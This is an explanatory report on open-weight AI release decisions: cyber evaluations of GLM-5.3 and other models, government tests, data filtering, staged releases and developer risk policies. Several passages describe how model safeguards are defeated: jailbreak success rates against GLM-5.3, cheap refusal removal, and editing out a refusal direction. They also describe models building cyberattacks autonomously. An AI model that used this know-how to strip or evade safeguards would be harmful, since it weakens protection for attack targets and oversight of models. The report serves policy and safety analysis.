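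Thinking Machines concluded that the release probably wouldn't add "material risk" beyond that of open models people could already download. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for example because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. This is useful because a test score usually doesn't reflect how easily someone without technical skills can get the same result.

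Thinking Machines has published a good description of its method but no scores, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to the best open models or how large a difference the company would have called material. The four outside testers make the assessment more credible, though the public mostly has to rely on the company's summary of their findings. Thinking Machines says its method will have to change as its models near the frontier, because there will no longer be stronger open models to compare them with.

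### How a fine-tune made GLM-5.3 more dangerous

A developer can create a new risk by training a public model further. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai released in June 2026. All the improvements came from post-training, which is large-scale fine-tuning.

| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
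| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploit flaws in 869 tasks | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same | 39 solved | 130 solved |

GLM-5.3 was only slightly better at finding flaws but far better at exploiting them. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage, from making the program crash to running the attacker's code, so a score of 54.4% doesn't mean the model built complete attacks on more than half of the tasks.

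Government testers have reported similar results. A US and British assessment also found that GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Z.ai calls this capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai may not have expected exploitation to improve so much, but it was training the model in a closely related skill.

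This result suggests that fine-tuning tests like OpenAI's may underestimate what a model's weights make possible. Wallace and colleagues' extra cyber training barely improved gpt-oss, while Z.ai's post-training more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation score. The models and the training differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, a test of GLM-5.2 in June using a modest fine-tune could easily have missed what a well-funded developer would achieve with the same base by August.

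A team should test its fine-tuned model against the base model as well as other developers' models. If the new capability comes from the fine-tuning, the fact that the base model is already public does not justify releasing the weights.

For a chatbot like Koala, the added risk was probably small. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on ChatGPT's answers improved a model's style and its ability to follow instructions much more than its knowledge. The most important test of such a model is whether it carries out harmful instructions that the base model would have handled badly.

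### How far open models trail closed ones

If closed models already have a dangerous capability, defenders can use those models to prepare before open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to measure how much time defenders have.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. The study also used simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a network of about 20 computers with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

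| Open model | Short tasks: closest closed model | Simulated network: closest closed model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older |

The institute concluded that leading open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network suggests that this model trails by more than seven months, but the institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

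The open models were cheaper too. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may do better than a comparison of single runs suggests.

UK AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

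In July, the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, after Moonshot had opened hosted access but before the planned release of the weights. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. In "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

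Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could be well below or well above 10%, but an open model could now sometimes carry out the whole attack by itself. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, since it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts and a route deliberately included for the attacker.

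### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and the launch intensified the argument about open weights. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with near-frontier cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Anthropic published the most detailed criticism, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), in September. It argues that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but didn't work on Anthropic's own protected models.

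*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports more of Anthropic's results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic sees this as crossing a threshold. If each model tried each task only once, four successes against none would be fairly weak evidence alone, but the improvement on ExploitBench supports the same conclusion.

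In another exercise, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

These results suggest that open models matched Mythos Preview at building this kind of attack within about five months, in line with UK AISI's estimate of the gap. The best closed models were still ahead, scoring 78.0% and 76.5% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's model card, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

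Z.ai disputes that only a few companies should control such tools. Baptista and Chen report that it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools for cyber defence too. Z.ai says that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics reply that these protections are harder to enforce once people have downloaded the weights. They are right about the screening and monitoring, which a private user can leave out. The refusals are trained into the weights, but according to Vonk, removing them costs about $1,200.

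Anthropic accepts that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Both Anthropic and Z.ai can cite this as evidence that capable models are useful for defence. Anthropic can argue that restricted access gave defenders a head start, and Z.ai can reply that a volunteer maintaining a widely used program probably wasn't among those organisations.

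It is harder to tell whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it. If an organisation takes six months to install updates, an attacker may have several months to use a flaw that the software's developer has already fixed. An open release is therefore likely to help well-staffed companies defend themselves more than it helps small hospitals with old computers.

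The developers in this dispute also have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and Z.ai benefits when people adopt its open ones. The government tests are therefore especially valuable, and they mostly support Anthropic's view of the capabilities. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But a capability test can't show how many people will use the model to attack others, or how well their targets will defend themselves.

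### Documented misuse

According to the researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) summarises his argument.

It weakens predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. Victims may take longer to discover a break-in, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. Nobody outside the attacker's group can see how the group uses a model on a private machine.

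The best-known cases of AI agents carrying out cyberattacks involved Anthropic's hosted model, Claude. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites Anthropic's reports on a criminal who used Claude to break into organisations and on an espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI. Anthropic could describe these cases because the attackers were using its servers. Attacks with open models are less likely to appear in such reports, so comparing counts of known cases would make open models look safer than they are. The cases are also evidence that a hosted model's safeguards don't stop every attacker.

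Saxe argues that criminal groups rarely depend on a single difficult task. They need to break into networks, stay there and extend their access. An agent that can help with all of this privately could let a few people run many more attacks. If Saxe is right, tests of how well a model exploits difficult vulnerabilities may miss much of the risk. A model could change crime substantially by doing ordinary work cheaply, and GLM-5.2 might already have been able to do that.

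The evidence of harm is much clearer for sexual images made without consent. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used open image models to make such images, harming real people. They think it is no longer practical to stop the general models from spreading, but that websites can and should remove versions tailored to making these images. A team releasing an image model should therefore pay particular attention to this misuse, even though it requires far less technical capability than a cyberattack.

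### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

If testing shows that a model has too much dangerous knowledge, the developer can try to suppress it with more training, but other people can usually undo this with a modest amount of fine-tuning. A more durable option is to prevent the model from learning the material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only how they filtered the data.

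Their filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the two-stage version, a small language model then classified the rest as keep or remove, so that ordinary biology could stay in. The stricter version skipped this step and removed all the remaining documents, about 8% of the data. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

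The filtered models contained much less knowledge about the dangerous topics and performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They were also substantially resistant to fine-tuning meant to add the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training.

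The limits are important:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.
- The models were small. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model could answer about half of the questions on a four-option test, on which guessing would score 25%. A larger model might work out more of what the filter removed.
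- The researchers built the keyword list from documents associated with the test they used to measure success, so the filter might miss more on topics that the test doesn't cover.
- The test measures harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so it doesn't directly measure whether someone could make a weapon.

OpenAI tried a weaker version of the idea with gpt-oss, and it had no clear effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. The two results are compatible, because a model can probably learn a fact from half as many documents but has more difficulty when nearly all are missing.

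The approach may work less well for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that biology depends heavily on specific findings, such as laboratory conditions and protocols, which a model learns from particular documents. Exploiting software relies more on general programming and reasoning skills, so a developer probably couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at ordinary coding.

Filtering is also mainly an option for developers who train base models. A team like Koala's has to accept what its base model has learned, but it can choose a base whose developer filtered the data, if a suitable one exists, and check its own training data for dangerous material. It should test the fine-tuned model both with and without a search tool, since most people who misuse it will have access to the internet.

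## Setting the order and pace of a staged release

A team that has tested its model can publish everything at once or widen access in steps. If it chooses steps, it should start with those it can undo, so it can still act on any problems they reveal.

Before each step, the team should write down what result would let it move to the next. If the team would publish the weights whatever happened in the demo, the demo isn't a test of whether to publish, though it may be useful for other reasons.

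A staged release can become irreversible before the team publishes the weights. Alpaca's data and recipe, for example, let anyone who had LLaMA train a similar model cheaply. For a fine-tune of a public base model, the team may need to hold back the data and the exact recipe for as long as the weights.

### GPT-2's four releases in 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a staged release with GPT-2, a base model it announced on 14 February 2019. It worried that people would use the largest version to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only the smallest version and withheld the training data and training code.

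| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, and older articles still use those figures.)

OpenAI staged this release by model size. It couldn't recall a version once it was available for public download, but it released the weaker models first while research partners studied the larger ones privately.

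When OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, it described what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell University had asked readers to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small last increase as a reason to publish the largest model. Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for extremist causes. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI thought too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

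The credibility scores are the best example of one step producing evidence for the next, because they let OpenAI compare the model it was about to release with one already public. The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with their downloads, and anyone planning a propaganda campaign had a reason to wait for the better model.

Critics objected that other people could build the model themselves. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent Brown University graduates, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that a public model would help people study how to detect generated text. OpenAI continued to withhold its model for nearly eleven weeks after a similar one became public.

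The critics were right that OpenAI couldn't control the technology by holding back its own copy. But the delay gained about six months before a public copy appeared, and researchers used some of that time to work on detection. Nobody has shown that the delay prevented any harm, and GPT-2 may have been too weak to cause much.

OpenAI had a similar problem with gpt-oss. It postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, but DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of it without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

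### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by access instead of model size. It had released the previous model, GLM-5.2, all at once. SemiAnalysis dates the GLM-5.2 weights repository to 16 June 2026, the day the model launched.

On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments until then. Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai planned to widen this group gradually and to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

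Ordinary customers seem to have had access to GLM-5.3 before its weights were released. SiliconANGLE reported at the time that the model was available through Z.ai's coding subscription. Both accounts could be right if subscribers got a service that blocked the sensitive functions. During the same fortnight, Z.ai was also offering the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to almost anyone, anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha.

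The weights came out between August 25 and 29, after a delay of 11 to 15 days. Accounts differ on the exact day, and Z.ai's model card gives no date. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights.

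### What two weeks could change

Once people had the weights, they could run GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's screening and monitoring and cheaply remove its refusals. Transformer reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, with the refusals edited out, have appeared since its release. According to Axios, Z.ai accepted at the launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3.

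A delay can still make a lasting difference if the developer learns something that stops the release, or if other people use the time to fix their software.

It is hard to judge whether Z.ai's assessments could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the approximate date before finishing them, which would have made a cancellation embarrassing, and its model card doesn't report their results. A very bad result might have changed the plan, but Z.ai hasn't said what would have counted as one.

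There is more evidence for the second benefit. On launch day Z.ai opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found in other people's software, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. According to Axios, some were in the Linux kernel, which most servers run, and others were in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

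Two weeks is a short time to fix that many flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If developers fixed half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they would fix about 28% in two weeks and 88% in 90 days, and users would still have to install the updates. Some of the work had probably started before 14 August, and the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had been looking for flaws since the spring, but the delay gave everyone else only a little extra time.

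A longer wait would hurt defenders too, since some organisations can't send private code to an outside server. But maintainers of public code can benefit from Z.ai's scanning service without downloading anything, so the argument for publishing quickly is weaker for them.

Z.ai could have based the release date on repairs instead of the calendar. For example, it could have promised to publish once developers had fixed 80% of the critical flaws it had reported, or after 90 days if that came first. At the rate assumed above, they would have reached 80% after about 70 days. Outsiders could have followed the progress on the disclosure site, and maintainers would have known how long they had.

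### Thinking Machines' stages

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines published on 31 July 2026, describes several kinds of access a developer can offer before releasing a model's weights.

| Access | Who gets it | Purpose | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early API | Vetted defenders | Finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers have the model | Yes |
| Monitored API | The public | Seeing how people try to misuse the model | Yes |
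| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders first | Building defensive tools; seeing what people can turn the model into | Yes |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how it fails and how dangerous it could become | Only if the weights stay on the developer's machines |
| Open weights | Everyone | Unrestricted use and research | No |

Hosted fine-tuning is a particularly useful addition. Users send training data to the developer's server, which trains a private version of the model without handing over the weights. The main new risk of publishing the weights is what people could do by changing the model, and the developer learns little about that from an ordinary API. With hosted fine-tuning, it can look for that risk while it can still monitor users and cut them off. Defenders also benefit from being able to fine-tune. Thinking Machines gives the example of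 the team that won a US government contest for automated cyber defence, which had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws.

Researchers studying the internals of open models learned that refusals can depend largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that people can edit this direction out. If developers had offered only APIs, the weakness would still have existed, but fewer people would have understood it.

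At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which may not be open weights. A model it holds back now might become safe to publish once defences have improved. The company also wants to move through the stages quickly, because lessons about an old model soon lose their value.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should pause a release, and it plans to publish stop conditions later. Until it does, two people could follow the same stages and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

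### The green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring of public reports.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as a staged release, a gated download or an API while the developer considers whether to publish.
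- Red: the model has crossed a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome in a particular field such as biological weapons, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. The model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three factors exceeds society's ability to withstand the harm. Under the framework, the developer should judge all four factors together instead of setting a pass mark for each.

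The developer has to plan for the most capable attacker. The limit should be lower for an open model than for a hosted one, because a host can catch some misuse.

The fourth factor is hard to apply to a public download. A model might be tolerable in a country whose hospitals and power companies install updates within days but not in one where they take a year. The developer can't publish the weights in only the first country, so it probably has to judge the release by the countries least able to cope.

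Outsiders would also struggle to check a developer's choice of zone, because the red lines are in a separate document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, and two careful people could reach different overall judgements. The zones are most useful for making a developer explain its reasoning.

The framework, which Z.ai co-wrote, uses Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. It says Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but its source is a statement Z.ai posted on X on 14 August, while the evaluations were still under way. The statement is good evidence of what Z.ai planned, but it can't show that Z.ai finished the evaluations or what the results were. The framework also doesn't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, which would have been a useful demonstration of the method.

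### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, which 程 (2026) describes in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights but sets conditions based on how a new model compares with existing ones.

| Level | Compared with other models | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the usual assessment |
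| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the leading hosted models | Only after a "red line" analysis, strict precautions and committee approval; it should consider a staged release |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading hosted models | No, unless the analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it |

DeepSeek gives each model a separate level for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The model's overall ranking doesn't affect these levels, as 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. A model that is mediocre in general could still reach L3 for cyberattacks. If DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, it also tests the model without the filters used in its hosted service.

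The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The safety staff have a formal say, but every permanent member works for the company that wants to release the model.

GLM-5.3's level, for example, could depend on the choice of test. By Z.ai's figures, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower on exploiting them. The first result would put it in L3 and the second in L2. The press accounts don't explain how DeepSeek would combine the two.

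A model's level can also change when other companies release models. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker model in L1 for cyberattacks, though the same model might have been in L2 a month earlier. 程 reports that DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could help correct for this if the committee takes the cumulative contribution seriously.

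Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the red lines that define the red zone, and DeepSeek's analysis uses the same red lines. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, in a report published on 25 November. An outside assessment is better than none, but Concordia AI will have difficulty noticing faults in red lines that it helped to write.

The policy document was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that other people had saved. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it.

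| Policy | What would stop the weights | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Not yet defined | No |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Crossing a red line set out in another document | Only in part, because the zone depends on an overall judgement |
| DeepSeek | Reaching L3 without a sufficient safety margin | The level, roughly, by running public tests; not the margin |

None of the three policies gives a number that would stop a release. DeepSeek's comes closest to a measurable stopping condition, because anyone with the right tests can compare a new model with the best existing ones. But the exception for L3 depends on an internal record, and 程 points out that measuring the margin is an unsolved problem.

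### What governments require

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. An open licence doesn't remove these duties. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the compute threshold. The Act doesn't prescribe a staged release or a waiting period, so a provider that has done the required work can publish the weights on the first day.

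A small fine-tune will usually fall below the Act's compute threshold for modified models. But compute can be a poor indicator of danger, as GLM-5.3's post-training showed.

According to the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of a downloaded model. These recommendations are guidance and do not create a licensing system. Chinese companies kept releasing open models, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, although observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force them to close their models.

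In the United States, press reports say the White House's framework for reviewing new models leaves out open-weight ones. In August, the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them, according to Axios. If the reports are accurate, the framework omits the models for which review before release matters most, since the government can still ask a company to change or withdraw a hosted model after launch.

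Government testers also need time. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, so defenders could use the findings but they came too late to affect the release. An assessment that long wouldn't have fitted into GLM-5.3's delay of 11 to 15 days. Kimi K3 is a better precedent, because the joint British and American test came before the planned release of its weights.

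### A release plan for one fine-tune

Suppose a university team has fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model to find and repair flaws in programs. The base model is licensed under Apache 2.0, and the team is free to publish its training data. A model good at repairing flaws may also be good at exploiting them, so the team decides to stage the release.

It starts by choosing a test for the weights. It writes 200 small programs with planted flaws, removes the refusals from both the base model and its own model, and asks each to exploit them. It decides beforehand that it will publish the weights only if it can rule out an increase of 10 percentage points or more. In other words, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval has to be below 10. If the base model solves 20 of the exercises, the possible results include these:

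| Solved by the fine-tuned model | Increase | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3 points | −3 to 9 | Continue with the plan |
| 30 | 5 points | −1 to 11 | Write more exercises and test again |
| 44 | 12 points | 5 to 19 | Hold back the weights, the training data and the exact recipe |

The first and second results differ by only four exercises, so the team needs to set the rule before it sees the scores. The 10-point limit is a judgement, and another team could reasonably choose 5. The team might also allow an exception if people can already download a model of similar size that does just as well. It should write the exception down in advance too, or it will be tempted to look for such a model after a bad result.

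If the first result is 26, the rest of the plan could look like this:

| When | What the team releases | What it needs before the next step | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | General training code, documentation, most of the ordinary bug-fixing questions with the model's answers, and a demo with filters and usage limits | A review of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations that finds no working attack on real software | A confirmed working attack, until the team understands how it happened |
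| Week 5 | Hosted fine-tuning for three outside security groups | The increase stays below the limit after the groups have tried to raise it; developers have fixed the real flaws the model found, or have had 90 days | A larger increase, or a serious flaw that developers need more time to fix |
| Week 9 or later | Full weights, training data, exact recipe and checksums | No further step | Nothing, once people have downloaded the files |

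The team keeps the exploit exercises and their solutions private throughout and publishes only a summary of the results.

The sample size is 3,000 because, if one conversation in 1,000 contained a working attack, a random sample of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Reading the conversations would take 50 hours at a minute each, which a small team could manage in four weeks. The result applies only to people willing to use a monitored demo, so the team can't use it to estimate what will happen after the weights are public.

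The security groups fill some of that gap by acting as attackers. They should use hosted fine-tuning if the team can arrange it, because giving the weights to even three trusted groups adds three places they could leak from. If the team has to hand over the weights, it should treat that step as irreversible and finish the other checks first.

Outside researchers are missing something at every stage:

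| Stage | What they can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Before day one | Nothing, unless the team publishes its rule in advance | Whether the team chose the limit before or after seeing the scores |
| Demo and code | Individual answers, the code, the ordinary questions | Whether the demo runs the weights that the team will publish; what the model does without the filters |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The three groups can measure how the model changes | The groups can't examine its internals; the public can't see their raw results or tell how hard they tried |
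| Open weights | The model's behaviour, its internals and the training recipe | The private exploit exercises; who is using the model and for what |

The team can partly address the first of these problems by publishing its limit, or a hash of the document that contains it, before testing. It can also let the security groups publish their conclusions without its approval. Once the weights are out, researchers can write their own exploit exercises and see whether they agree with the team.

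If the model fails the test, the team can remove the training examples that look most like exploits, train again and repeat the test, which is practical when fine-tuning takes hours. It can also keep the hosted version open to vetted defenders and reconsider releasing the weights in six months. The code and the ordinary questions can stay public in either case.

Someone else may also publish a similar model while the team is waiting, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-2. The team should then run its exercises on that model. If the model does as well as the team's own, holding back the weights protects very little, and the team can publish early. The plan shouldn't change if the two models only look similar on general tests.

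Most fine-tunes need much less than nine weeks. A team with a general chatbot like Koala could spend a day or two comparing its responses to harmful instructions with the base model's, run the demo for a week and then publish everything its licences allow. A longer wait would mostly delay other researchers.
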